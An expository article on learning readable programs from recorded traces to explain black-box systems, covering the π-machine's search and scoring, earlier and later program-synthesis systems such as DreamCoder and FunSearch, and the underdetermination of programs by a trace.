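# Learning readable programs from observed traces to explain black-box systems

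## Traces, black boxes and readable programs

Program induction infers a computer program from a record of a system's behaviour. An instrument or a piece of software records what the system does, and an algorithm searches for source code that reproduces the record. Researchers use the method to explain black boxes, which are systems whose inputs, states or outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not know or cannot read. If the search succeeds, people can study the program instead of the system.

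In *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) described the π-machine (short for "program-induction machine"), a system that takes a recorded run and returns a short program in the style of the LISP family of programming languages. They applied it to simulated physical systems such as a pendulum, to a neural network that plays the video game Pong, and to people stacking blocks on a screen. They claimed that such programs expose the causes at work in a system, which is a stronger claim than that the programs fit the data.

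### Transition systems and traces

A transition system is a mathematical description of anything that changes in steps. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function δ: S × A → S that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Actions can carry numbers, as in accel(θ), where θ is the amount of acceleration. A trace is the sequence of state-action pairs (s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>)) that the system produces from step 1 to step T. Each pair determines the next state: s<sub>t+1</sub> = δ(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>)).

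Take a room heater with a sealed control box. An observer can see the target temperature g, the room temperature r and the amount of heat the box supplies at each step. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one unit of heat warms the room by one degree and no heat escapes.

| Step | Target g | Room r | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | heat(4) |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | heat(2) |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | heat(1) |
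| 4 | 20 | 19 | heat(0.5) |
| 5 | 20 | 19.5 | heat(0.25) |

One line of code reproduces the last column:

```
(heat (* 0.5 (- g r)))
```

The program subtracts the room temperature from the target and supplies half the difference as heat. At step 1 the difference is 8, so the program supplies 4. The same calculation gives the heat in the other four rows.

The program reproduces the actions, while the temperatures come from the recorded trace. Similarly, the π-machine loads the next observed state into memory after each action, and the program computes its next action from that state. Errors therefore do not accumulate from step to step, as they could if the program ran without the observed states.

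The same formalism has to cover very different systems. For the pendulum, the state is an angle and an angular velocity, and the "action" is the pendulum's acceleration at that instant, which nobody chooses. For Pong, the state is the position of the ball and the two paddles, and the action is a move of one paddle. For the block-stacking task, the state is the position of every cube, and the person picks up or places a cube at some location. Penkov and Ramamoorthy have the user define when two action sequences count as equivalent, using one function that scores the difference between two actions and another that compares the lengths of the sequences.

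Someone must also choose the variables. A video frame contains no number labelled "ball height", so a detector, a component that turns raw data into named variables, has to supply one. Penkov and Ramamoorthy consider this an advantage because users can ask questions in their own terms, but it also limits programs to the variables the detectors provide.

### Programs as nested function calls

LISP writes every operation as a function name followed by its arguments, all enclosed in brackets. The expression 2x + v becomes (+ (* 2 x) v). This is called prefix notation because the function comes first. An argument may itself be a function call, so calls can nest to any depth. A functional program is built from such calls, ideally to pure functions, which always return the same output for the same input and change nothing else.

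The nesting defines a tree, known as the syntax tree of the program. For the heater it looks like this:

```
heat
└── *
    ├── 0.5
    └── -
        ├── g
        └── r
```

The branching points are function calls. The leaves are either variables (g and r), whose values come from the trace, or constants (0.5), which an algorithm can tune. The π-machine searches by replacing leaves with small subtrees, and each replacement gives a slightly larger program. Penkov and Ramamoorthy wrote the π-machine in Clojure, a LISP dialect whose code has the same form as its data, so one program can easily take apart and assemble another.

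Neural networks have a closely related structure. Deep-learning software stores a network as a computational graph, a diagram of operations through which numbers flow from input to output. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability that something belongs to a class, is small enough to write out both ways. With two inputs x1 and x2, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum z through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. As a computational graph:

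```
x1 ─┐
    * ─┐
w1 ─┘  │
       + ─┐
x2 ─┐  │  │
    * ─┘  + ── sigmoid ── p
w2 ─┘     │
b ────────┘
```

And as a functional program:

```
(sigmoid (+ (+ (* w1 x1) (* w2 x2)) b))
```

Penkov and Ramamoorthy use logistic regression to make the same comparison, and their method depends on this comparison. The network and the program both describe compositions of pure functions applied to input data, so the procedure that adjusts the weights of a network can also adjust the constants in a program.

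Conversely, one could write out a deep network as a LISP program with millions of constants, but nobody could read it. To be readable, a program must be short and its variables must stand for things the reader recognises, so notation alone is not enough.

### Programs from examples and from worked steps

Computer scientists were recovering programs from traces by the early 1970s. *Automatic Program Synthesis Reports* (1973) includes a detailed algorithm for the task and a warning that its search can take a long time for any nontrivial program. In *Automatic Program Synthesis from Example Problems*, Siklóssy and Sykas (1975) used one program to solve sample problems, including repetitive robot tasks. They treated each solution as a trace of the algorithm they wanted and used a second program to write recursive code (code that calls itself) from it. In *Constructing Programs from Example Computations*,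 Biermann and Krishnaswamy (1976) described a system in which a person worked through a calculation on a display with a light pen. The system stored every step and then constructed the shortest possible program from this history.

A second line of work started from only input-output pairs, which show where a computation began and ended but not the steps in between. Summers's *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* describes THESYS, which built recursive LISP programs from such pairs. THESYS first worked out a specific computation for each example, then conditions for choosing between these computations, and then a recurrence that covered them all. For instance, a function that returns the last item of a list computes (first x) for a one-item list, (first (rest x)) for two items, and (first (rest (rest x))) for three, where rest drops the first item. Each expression is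 the previous one applied to (rest x), and that regularity gives a recursive program for lists of any length.

*TerpreT*, a 2016 Microsoft Research report by Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, dates the learning of programs from input-output examples back at least to work by Summers in 1977 and Alan Biermann in 1978. The report describes FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text transformation from a few examples, as the most visible success of this approach.

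The difference between pairs and traces matters because many programs can share the same inputs and outputs. If a program turns (3 1 2) into (1 2 3), it could be using any sorting method, but a list of the swaps it made rules most of them out. For this reason, Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *The Shape of a Program*, a study of the trace-to-program problem, prefer traces when the aim is to reverse-engineer old software, analyse malware or interpret an opaque agent. They also describe a 2018 system by Shin, Polosukhin and Song that predicts the missing trace from input-output pairs and then writes the code from it. This improved results considerably on Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. The first step of THESYS had done something similar some forty years earlier.

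This advantage shrinks when the black box is a trained network. A trace of Pong shows the intermediate steps of the game but not those of the network's computation, because each row records only the network's input (the positions) and output (the move). Similarly, the five rows of the heater's trace reveal nothing about the wiring of the control box. Biermann and Krishnaswamy's traces were much richer evidence because they recorded the steps of the calculation itself. Usage in the field further blurs the distinction between recorded steps and input-output pairs. In one of their three test domains, Ghanem and Finkbeiner study programs without intermediate states, and there a "trace" is a series of input-output pairs in which one element of the input runs through all its possible values.

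Ehud Shapiro framed the subject in terms of logic. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and running it means deriving what follows from them. *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) defines a "model inference problem" that covers both machine learning and program synthesis from examples. Its algorithm follows Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation, keeping a set of rules as its current conjecture and revising them when facts contradict them. Shapiro showed that for certain families of problems the method identifies the correct model in the limit, meaning that after finitely many facts it settles on a correct answer and never changes it. *Algorithmic program debugging* (Shapiro, 1983) combined inductive inference with finding errors in programs, and Penkov and Ramamoorthy cite the book as pioneering work in their field.

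The aim has since shifted from avoiding writing code to explaining black-box systems. Biermann and Krishnaswamy's users already knew the procedure, so they could check whether the finished program was the one they meant. When the trace comes from a black box, nobody knows beforehand what the program should be, so it is much harder to tell whether the search has found the right one.

### Programs kept in weights

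A deep network stores what it has learned in its weights, often millions of numbers with no individual meaning. Penkov and Ramamoorthy contrast such networks with decision trees and lists of if-then rules, whose tight structure lets a user ask the same model several kinds of question. They write that deep networks usually need training for each kind of query. Gaunt and colleagues note that, unlike ordinary software, trained networks typically lack external storage, compact source code and explicit control flow (the loops and if-statements that direct a computation). The lack of control flow matters in practice because a loop works on a list of any length, while networks trained on short sequences can struggle with longer ones.

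Some neural networks learn algorithms. A neural Turing machine connects a network, called the controller, to an external memory that it can read and write. A neural programmer-interpreter builds larger procedures by calling smaller ones. Both learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights by small amounts to reduce error, and researchers often call this program induction too. But neither produces source code. Gaunt and colleagues point out that the program stays inside the controller, so people can understand it only through what it does on specific inputs. Explaining such a machine therefore means treating it as another black box and collecting traces from it.

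The neural programmer-interpreter also shows that learning from traces does not guarantee a readable result. It learned by imitating complete execution traces, which Ghanem and Finkbeiner describe as expensive step-by-step supervision, and it still kept its procedures in weights. The kind of evidence and the kind of output are separate choices:

| | Result in source code | Result in network weights |
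|---|---|---|
| From input-output pairs | THESYS, FlashFill | Neural Turing machine |
| From traces | The 1976 light-pen system, the π-machine | Neural programmer-interpreter |

The π-machine borrows from the right-hand column. Its design, a memory unit with a controller, is modelled on the neural Turing machine and its successor, the differentiable neural computer. It also relies on gradient descent, as they do, but it produces a LISP-like program.

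### The 2017 claim

Engineers increasingly put learned models inside the decision loops of robots and other machines. Penkov and Ramamoorthy argue that accurate prediction is not enough there, because the designer also needs to see the causal mechanisms. They propose programs as models that "capture the invariant structure in the observed data", and hold that explaining a black box this way makes it possible to discover causal mechanisms and make more robust predictions. *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017), a paper for a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning, repeats the claim without the block-stacking experiment.

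An invariant is a quantity or relation that stays the same over time or across traces. In the heater's trace, for example, the heat supplied is always half the gap between the target and room temperatures. A causal mechanism is a dependence that still holds under intervention, when somebody sets a variable to a chosen value instead of only observing it. We can't tell from the trace's five rows whether the halving rule describes a mechanism, because they don't include anyone opening a window or turning the dial.

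They give several reasons for using programs, the most obvious being that people can read them. A program also gives answers about situations that never occurred. For example, if the room is at 19 degrees and somebody raises the target to 25, the heater program gives 3 units of heat. The real heater might behave differently, however. The target never changed in the trace, so a program with the number 20 in place of g fits all five rows equally well, and it gives 0.5 units in the same situation.

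Programs also suit model checking, a family of formal methods for testing whether a property holds in every state that a model can reach. A small proof of this kind shows that the room in the heater program can never overshoot the target. The next temperature is r + 0.5(g − r), which equals (r + g)/2 and so always lies between the room temperature r and the target g. No number of recorded runs could establish this for all temperatures. The proof applies to the real heater only as far as the program, and the assumption that no warmth escapes, match it.

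Penkov and Ramamoorthy also argue that programs help a learner generalise, even from a single example. They cite 2015 work by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum that used programs to represent human-like concepts. The π-machine can work from a single trace.

These are mostly reasons to expect programs to be useful. In the experiments, only Penkov and Ramamoorthy inspect and comment on the programs. They ran no model checker and did not ask outside readers what they understood. They also set aside the wider problem of generalisation, including the open question of how many traces a learner needs, and aim for "locally valid program fragments" that give useful insight. That aim is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the talk of causes, because a fragment can be valid near the recorded data and fail when someone intervenes to change a variable. They did not make such changes to any of the systems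 they set out to explain.

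## How a readable program is found

Finding the heater program means searching for the functions it calls, the variables it uses and the values of its constants. Constants vary smoothly, so the π-machine can improve them a little at a time with gradient descent. This doesn't work for functions, because there is nothing halfway between addition and subtraction, so the π-machine uses a separate search over syntax trees to find the program's structure.

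### Running a program against the trace

The π-machine measures how badly a program ρ fits a trace with a loss, L:

L(ρ) = Σ<sub>t</sub> σ<sub>act</sub>(executed action at t, recorded action at t) + σ<sub>len</sub>(T, T′)

T is the number of actions in the trace and T′ is the number that the program executes. The first term adds up the differences between executed and recorded actions over the steps that both sequences contain. The second penalises a sequence of the wrong length. For the pendulum and Pong, Penkov and Ramamoorthy used the plain difference between two numbers as the action error and set the length penalty to zero. Block stacking has two kinds of action, so the action error is the distance between the executed and recorded locations if the action is of the right kind, and the largest distance possible on the screen otherwise. The length penalty for block stacking is the square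 of the difference in length.

Take the heater again, and suppose the search already has the right structure but the wrong constant:

```
(heat (* k (- g r)))      with k = 0.3
```

In the forward pass, the π-machine executes this program from the inside out. It reads the target (20) and the room temperature (12), subtracts to get 8 and multiplies to get 2.4. Each time it executes an arithmetic function, it adds the call and its arguments to the call trace. When it reaches the action, heat, it compares 2.4 with the 4 units in the observed trace and gets an error of 1.6. If the error exceeds a fixed threshold, the run stops. Otherwise the π-machine advances its clock, loads the next observed state and continues. A poor program therefore stops early, and it gets further along the trace as its constants improve.

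### Tuning constants and swapping variables

The backward pass calculates how a small change in each leaf of the syntax tree would change the error. Automatic differentiation does this by going through the call trace in reverse and multiplying the rates of change of the individual functions, which the π-machine must have in advance. For functions of vectors, these rates form a table called a Jacobian matrix. In the example, raising the output by one unit lowers the error by one. Raising k by one unit raises the output by 8, so the gradient of the error with respect to k is −8. The gradient is −0.3 for g and 0.3 for r.

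The AdaGrad optimiser then moves each constant in the direction that lowers the error. It divides each step by the square root of the sum of that constant's squared gradients so far, so a constant that has had large gradients moves in smaller steps. With a base step of 0.1, k goes from 0.3 to 0.4 on the first update. If the gradient is −8 again, the divisor grows from 8 to about 11.3 and k moves to about 0.47.

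Variables are harder to adjust because r stands for whatever the room temperature is, so the optimiser can't add 0.1 to it. But the gradient still shows whether a larger or smaller number would fit better in that position. The π-machine therefore temporarily replaces the variable with an ordinary number and uses AdaGrad to adjust it. After each adjustment, the π-machine looks for the variable whose current value is closest to that number. It stores the current values in a KD-tree, a data structure that divides space into regions to make finding the nearest point faster.

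Suppose the trace also includes the outdoor temperature o, which is 5 degrees, and the candidate is (heat (* 0.5 (- g o))). At step 1 this gives 7.5 units instead of 4. The π-machine replaces o with a number that starts at 5, and gradient descent increases it. Once the number passes 8.5, it is closer to the room temperature r, which is 12, than to the outdoor temperature, so the π-machine sets it to 12 and continues with r in place of o. The program now gives exactly 4. The π-machine also clears AdaGrad's history for all the constants, because the old gradients were computed for a different program.

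With this trick, the search doesn't have to try every variable in every position. However, it relies on variables having similar values at one moment, which has nothing to do with what they mean. If the humidity reading happened to be 11, the moving number would reach it before it reached the room temperature. Later steps of the trace may correct this mistake, but only if the gradient there leads away from humidity.

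### Growing the syntax tree

Tuning cannot turn a program that scales one variable into one that subtracts one variable from another. To change a program's structure, the π-machine searches a graph of all possible syntax trees. One tree links to another if replacing a single leaf with one function call turns the first into the second. The search starts from an empty program and uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that keeps a queue of candidates and always continues from the most promising one.

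In each round, the π-machine takes the best candidate from the queue and checks whether it matches the trace closely enough. If so, that program is the answer. If not, the π-machine picks the leaf with the largest gradient, because a change there should affect the error most, and builds every function call of a suitable type that could replace it. Each argument of the new call can be a constant or a variable, so n suitable functions of up to a arguments each give at most 2<sup>a</sup> × n new candidates. For example, three functions of two arguments give 12. The π-machine tunes all the new candidates in parallel and adds them to the queue.

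New constants start at small random values and new variables are chosen at random from memory. The search then uses the KD-tree to find better ones. Without the KD-tree, the number of possible programs would grow much faster. If a trace had ten variables and the search listed each of them separately, a single function of two arguments would have 11 × 11 = 121 versions instead of 4. Even for the pendulum, with only a position and a velocity, Penkov and Ramamoorthy counted about 17,000 possible programs of depth two.

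An ordinary A* search would expand every leaf, while the gradient rule saves work by expanding only one. The rule's weakness is that gradients depend on units. In the heater example, the gradients have sizes 8 for the constant and 0.3 for each temperature. Recording the temperatures in tenths of a degree would change these to 80 and 0.03, making the search more likely to replace the constant even though the program and the heater are the same.

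### Weighing simplicity against error

The queue ranks candidates by C + L, where L is the loss and C measures complexity. C is 10 times the depth of the syntax tree, plus 5 for each constant and 1 for each variable. A program that scales one variable, (* k x), has a depth of one, so its C is 10 + 5 + 1 = 16. A weighted sum of two variables, (+ (* k1 x) (* k2 v)), has a depth of two, so its C is 20 + 10 + 2 = 32. The enclosing action, such as heat, is the same for both and isn't counted here. Penkov and Ramamoorthy chose these weights so that the search would rank short programs that use the variables in the trace above programs full of free constants.

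Whether it does so depends on the size of L. Suppose the simpler program has an error of 10 and the weighted sum an error of 1. If the person preparing the data switches to a unit ten times smaller, for example from centimetres to millimetres, both errors become ten times larger while C stays the same:

| Program | C | L | C + L | L in smaller units | C + L in smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
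| Scale one variable | 16 | 10 | 26 | 100 | 116 |
| Weighted sum of two | 32 | 1 | 33 | 10 | 42 |

The simpler program ranks first in one unit and last in the other. A longer trace has a similar effect, since L sums the errors over all steps. The preference for short programs therefore depends partly on the unit and length of the recorded trace.

The score also affects what A* can guarantee. In route-finding, A* ranks each place by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the first route it completes is the shortest. Penkov and Ramamoorthy treat C as the cost of reaching a program and L as "the distance to the desired goal". But L measures error, which has no fixed relation to the complexity a program still has to gain, so L may overestimate the remaining cost.

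In the smaller units above, suppose one more function call would turn the simpler program, (* k x), into (* k (+ x v)), which matches the trace exactly. The new program has a depth of two, one constant and two variables, so its cost is 20 + 5 + 2 = 27. The remaining cost from (* k x) is therefore 27 − 16 = 11, but L estimates it at 100, so (* k x) waits in the queue with a score of 16 + 100 = 116. Another branch may lead to a tangled program with a depth of four, four constants and four variables, whose cost is 40 + 20 + 4 = 64. If that program also matches the trace and the steps leading to it score below 116, the search returns it and never reaches (* k (+ x v)).

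Making L very small would help, because the search would then work through programs roughly in order of complexity. But it would also be much slower, and this still wouldn't restore the guarantee. The π-machine expands only one leaf at a time, starts from random values and can get stuck where no small change to a constant reduces the error. C can also fall as a program grows. For example, replacing the constant in (+ (* k x) p) with a sum of two new variables removes 5 from C and adds 2, and the depth stays at two. The usual proof that A* finds the shortest route assumes that no step has a negative length. So when the π-machine returns a short program that fits, a shorter one may still exist.

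### What the π-machine could not write

In all their experiments, Penkov and Ramamoorthy allowed only vector addition, subtraction and scaling. When the scale factors are constants, every program for a number such as heat or acceleration reduces to a weighted sum of variables plus a constant. Many simple devices don't work that way, such as a common thermostat that gives full heat below 19 degrees and none above. The thermostat's rule needs an if-statement, so the π-machine can only return the closest weighted sum.

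In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Structured Task Related Abstractions*, Penkov (2019) explains why branching is difficult. Gradients can pass through the code inside each branch but not through the condition that chooses between them. Moving the thermostat's threshold from 19 to 19.1 degrees doesn't change the output unless the trace contains a temperature between the two. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Penkov suggests using a separate solver to choose the condition. He also notes that variables must be real numbers, which makes it awkward to record whether an object exists or how many there are, and that the programs cannot carry information from one time step to the next. None of them could, for example, give extra heat after the room had been cold for an hour.

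With branches and a way for a program to call itself at the next time step, the language could describe any machine that has a fixed number of internal states. If programs could also read and write memory freely, the language could in principle express any computation. Penkov advises against going that far, because the search becomes much harder as the language grows. He instead recommends richer domain-specific languages, which are small languages with functions chosen for one kind of problem.

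A person also had to supply the detectors, and the choice of detectors determines much of the explanation before the search begins. For example, no program for Pong could refer to the game's score, because the detector output only positions.

### Learning the detectors from a program

The opposite problem is to learn the variables when the program is already known. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) splits an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, into two parts. A neural network called the perceptor turns an image s into symbols σ, such as a position and an angle. A program ρ written by a person turns those symbols into an action. The perceptor outputs a probability for each possible set of symbols, ψ<sub>θ</sub>(σ | s), where θ is the network's weights. The agent draws symbols from this distribution and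 runs the program on them.

Training uses REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method. The agent acts for a while and collects rewards, and the algorithm then makes choices more likely if they led to more reward than expected. For this it needs the gradient of the probability of everything that happened. Penkov and Ramamoorthy prove that the program drops out of this gradient:

∇<sub>θ</sub> log p(trace) = Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log ψ<sub>θ</sub>(σ<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

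The probability of an action is the perceptor's probability for the symbols multiplied by a term that depends on which action the program returns for them. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the program's term does not depend on the network's weights, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. The method therefore works with any program that returns an action in finite time, including programs with loops and if-statements. The π-machine could not handle these because it had to differentiate the program itself.

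The first test was to balance a pole on a moving cart from four consecutive greyscale images. The program was a controller from engineering textbooks. It computes x + 2.25ẋ + 30.74α + 7.07α̇, where x is the cart's position, α is the pole's angle and a dot marks a velocity. It pushes the cart one way if the result is positive and the other way if not. The agent with this program came close to the maximum reward after about 3,000 training iterations, while a network without it took about 7,000, but the agent's rewards varied more.

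Penkov and Ramamoorthy then compared the learned symbols with the true state. The controller's cost function fixes the symbols only up to scale and rotation, so they first aligned the two using one labelled episode. The position and angle matched closely, but the two velocities did not. They found that the controller can balance the pole without the velocities, so training did not require the network to learn them.

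Although the code is readable, a misleading variable name is a problem for anyone who wants to use the program as an explanation. One term, with a weight of 7.07, is named for the pole's angular velocity, but the number in that position doesn't match the pole's velocity. A reader who trusted the name would conclude that the agent reacts to how fast the pole is falling.

The results were similar in a Minecraft-like world of 5 × 5 squares, where the program was a general route planner with loops and a priority queue. The agent neared the best possible average reward of about 11.35 in 2,000 iterations, while a plain network took more than 30,000 to approach 10. The perceptor learned the agent's position well but made more mistakes about its orientation. A simpler perceptor was even less accurate about orientation. Penkov and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the agent's ability to move to any neighbouring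 square whichever way it faces. They also reused the trained perceptor for a new task, fetching a block of wood, and added a second network to locate the block.

Perceptor gradients need a reward and an environment to train in. They train a new agent and do not explain an existing one from its recorded trace. Black boxes usually present a harder case, because neither the program nor the detectors are available. Penkov leaves open the question of how to learn both. He doubts that simply alternating between them would work, and suggests a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks.

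### Growing a library of functions

The π-machine begins every search with the same few functions, however many programs it has already found. In 2020, Ellis, Wong and colleagues, in *DreamCoder*, described a system that builds up its own language as it solves problems. Its name comes from a cycle of one waking phase and two sleeping phases:

- While awake, DreamCoder tries to solve a set of tasks. It runs through programs in the order that a neural network considers most likely, and keeps up to five solutions for each task.
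- In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that several solutions have in common and adds it to a library as a new function.
- In the dreaming phase, it trains the neural network on solutions it has already found and on problems it makes up by running random programs from the library.

The abstraction phase has to find common code even in programs that look different. For example, one program may double every number in a list while another subtracts one from each. In basic LISP, both are recursive functions, and the code they share is mixed in with the code that differs. DreamCoder rewrites each program in equivalent ways until the shared code appears as a separate function, map, which applies an operation to every item of a list. There are around 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite these small programs, and Ellis and colleagues designed a data structure that represents them all in about a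 million nodes.

Ellis and colleagues say that the difficulty of a search grows roughly like breadth raised to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each choice and depth is the length of the program. The library reduces depth by making programs shorter, and the network reduces breadth by ruling out unlikely functions. In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers with a program of five function calls. The same program written in the original functions has 32 calls, and brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Versions without the library or without the network did worse across the domains tested.

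DreamCoder also handles formulas with constants. For curves such as 1.7x² − 2.1x + 1.8, it searches for the structure and uses gradient descent inside that search to fit the numbers, much as the π-machine does, but it weighs error against complexity more cleanly. It multiplies the probability of the data given the program by the probability of the program given the library. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into an error term plus a complexity term, which is the same form as C + L, except that both terms come from probabilities. A change of units doesn't affect the ranking, as long as the assumed noise changes too, because it adds the same amount to every program's error.

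When there is only one black box to explain, it is unclear where the library would come from. Ellis and colleagues typically trained DreamCoder on 100 to 200 related tasks, for about a day on 20 to 100 processors, while the π-machine works from one trace. A short program can also depend on several layers of learned functions. The five-call sorting program uses a function for the nth largest number, which calls one for the maximum, which calls one that filters a list. DreamCoder does not give these functions meaningful names, so a reader has to work out what they do before the code reads as naturally as Ellis and colleagues say it does.

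### Language models that propose code

In 2019 Penkov thought that finding new algorithms would probably remain out of reach for decades. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, which found new rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive. It also found a set of 512 points that improved on the best known answer to a problem in combinatorics, though only 4 of 140 runs did so. FunSearch uses a large language model to write new programs, rather than changing programs one leaf at a time.

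The user provides a function that scores programs and a skeleton with one part left open. For the heater, it might look like this in the language Python:

```
def evaluate(trace):
    return -sum(abs(heat(g, r) - recorded)
                for g, r, recorded in trace)

def heat(g, r):      # the language model rewrites this part
    return 0
```

FunSearch then repeats a loop. It picks two earlier programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The language model writes a third version that continues the pattern. FunSearch runs that version, scores it and stores it for later prompts. To keep the programs varied, it maintains several populations, called islands. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them from one good program. In the experiments the language model wrote about a million programs.

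The loop only needs to run the code, so the code need not be differentiable. The model could write the thermostat's rule, a loop or, if the skeleton allows it, code that remembers earlier temperatures. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial improvement and a skeleton that isolates the part to be written. A trace offers all three, and the loss L rewards partial improvement because it falls gradually as a program's output gets closer to the trace.

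Language models also tend to write code that resembles what people write. Romera-Paredes and colleagues count this as an advantage over older evolutionary methods, and it does help with readability. But it is also a risk when explaining black boxes, because a model can guess a plausible program for Pong without any trace if the variables have names like ball and paddle. The score will remove bad guesses, but among programs that fit equally well, the search is more likely to find the familiar one.

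*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared feeding scored programs back into the search with simply asking the model many times and keeping the best answer. The programs allocate a mobile network's capacity, and every run had 64 proposals from the same model. Prompting alone improved little after the first few attempts, while all the versions that used feedback kept improving.

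The original FunSearch gave the model very little feedback. It discarded programs that crashed or ran too long, so the model received no information about what had gone wrong. For the rest, the model received only their code and their order. The π-machine's gradient at least pointed to a particular leaf, but a single score for a whole program doesn't point to any part of it. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) addresses this by recording which components each edit added, removed or changed, and how every measurement changed as a result. These records made the search faster and more consistent, led to better programs, and required no extra evaluations.

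### Letting the model run experiments

Newer systems let the model test its ideas before it submits a program for scoring. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language model agent works on each island throughout the search. The agent edits a program, writes and runs its own analysis scripts, and decides when to submit the program. It then receives the program's measurements or, if the program crashes, the type of error and where in the code it occurred. The agent doesn't see the full error message, because a program could use it to leak the hidden test data.

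Peng and colleagues tested whether the experiments mattered by running the same system without them. In the bin-packing task, the version with experiments wasted less space with each of three language models, by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. They then tested the system on recovering twelve known equations from data, which is closer to explaining a black box. The comparison included SR-Scientist, a single agent with tools for analysing data; LLM-SR, which uses a FunSearch-style loop and fits the constants numerically; and PySR, which evolves formulas without a language model.

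| Method | Equations recovered (of 12) | Programs formally scored | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 11 | 316 | 6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 6 | 3,988 | 12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 6 | 83 | 6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 12,000 | 111.34 |
| PySR | 1 | not given | not given |

"Recovered" means that the chosen equation has the right structure, either exactly or with extra terms too small to matter. The gap is large, but each method tried each equation only once, so luck may have contributed. Two of AgenticEvolve's eleven successes are also weaker than the rest, because two inputs always changed together in those problems. The data could not separate the inputs' effects, so Peng and colleagues accepted a simplified equation.

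One of the twelve problems shows what the experiments add. It describes a population P whose growth rises and falls with time t:

Ṗ = P(a + bP + c sin ωt)

Fitting a, b and c is easy if the frequency ω is known, but otherwise the usual fitting procedure gets stuck at a wrong frequency, which makes the correct structure look like a bad one. The π-machine's gradient descent could get stuck in the same way. The agents on all three islands of AgenticEvolve avoided this by writing a script that tried many frequencies, fitted the other constants for each and kept the best. Without experiments, the system submitted one frequency after another for scoring and needed more than a hundred submissions on one island to reach the right value.

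Low error did not guarantee the right structure. On one problem, the version without experiments chose an equation with a normalised error of about two billionths on data outside the training range, but its form was wrong. In five cases, AgenticEvolve found the exact equation during its search, but the final selection, which weighs error against size, chose an equation with small superfluous terms instead.

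The same kind of loop can write detectors. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) uses FunSearch to produce programs that spot events such as a bounce or a rolling ball in recordings of simulated physics. A person or a language model supplies a list of labels, and the search writes a detector for each. The detectors are code, so people can read them, unlike a perceptor network.

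Memery and Subr score a detector on four quantities. It gains points if it gives similar results for recordings in which objects move similarly, and if it finds something that existing detectors miss. It loses points for long code and slow execution. The score does not measure whether a detector labelled "bounce" responds to bounces. A later stage combines detectors from several runs and weights them by reliability, which may remove some bad ones, but a reader of a program built on such detectors would still have to check their code or watch them run before trusting the names.

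## What a trace can and cannot determine

The halving rule fits all five rows of the heater's trace, but so does a table that plays back the five recorded actions in order. Every program that adds a term c × z to the halving rule also fits, where c is any number and z is (r − 12)(r − 16)(r − 18)(r − 19)(r − 19.5), because one of these brackets is zero in each row. At other temperatures, the programs give different outputs. At 14 degrees, the halving rule supplies 3 units of heat, while the version with c = 0.01 supplies 7.4.

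A sixth row would rule out almost all of these programs, but multiplying z by one more bracket gives a new set that fits six rows. The same trick works for a trace of any length, so infinitely many programs always fit, which philosophers call underdetermination. A search that returns a single program therefore needs some criterion that doesn't come from the trace. The π-machine favors shallow trees with few constants, and the usual justification is that simpler explanations are more likely to be right.

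### Weighing programs by length

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each program a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin ℓ times. The learner discards every program that contradicts the record and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the rest. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of either one or zero, in the terms used by *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

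Suppose someone records the heater for 100 steps in a draughty room, with the target still at 20, and stores each action in 8 bits. A table of the actions takes 800 bits. If each symbol of a program also takes 8 bits, the formula (* 0.5 (- g r)) takes 40, because it has five symbols, not counting the brackets, which are only there for the reader. The formula therefore has a weight of 2<sup>−40</sup> and the table 2<sup>−800</sup>, a ratio of 2<sup>760</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>229</sup>. The number of possible tables doesn't make up for this, because a table that also predicts future steps needs more bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of such tables but halves the weight of each.

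The weights help much less in rejecting the rival formula (* 0.5 (- 20 r)), which has 20 in place of g. It also has five symbols and fits all 100 steps, so it ties with the formula that uses g.

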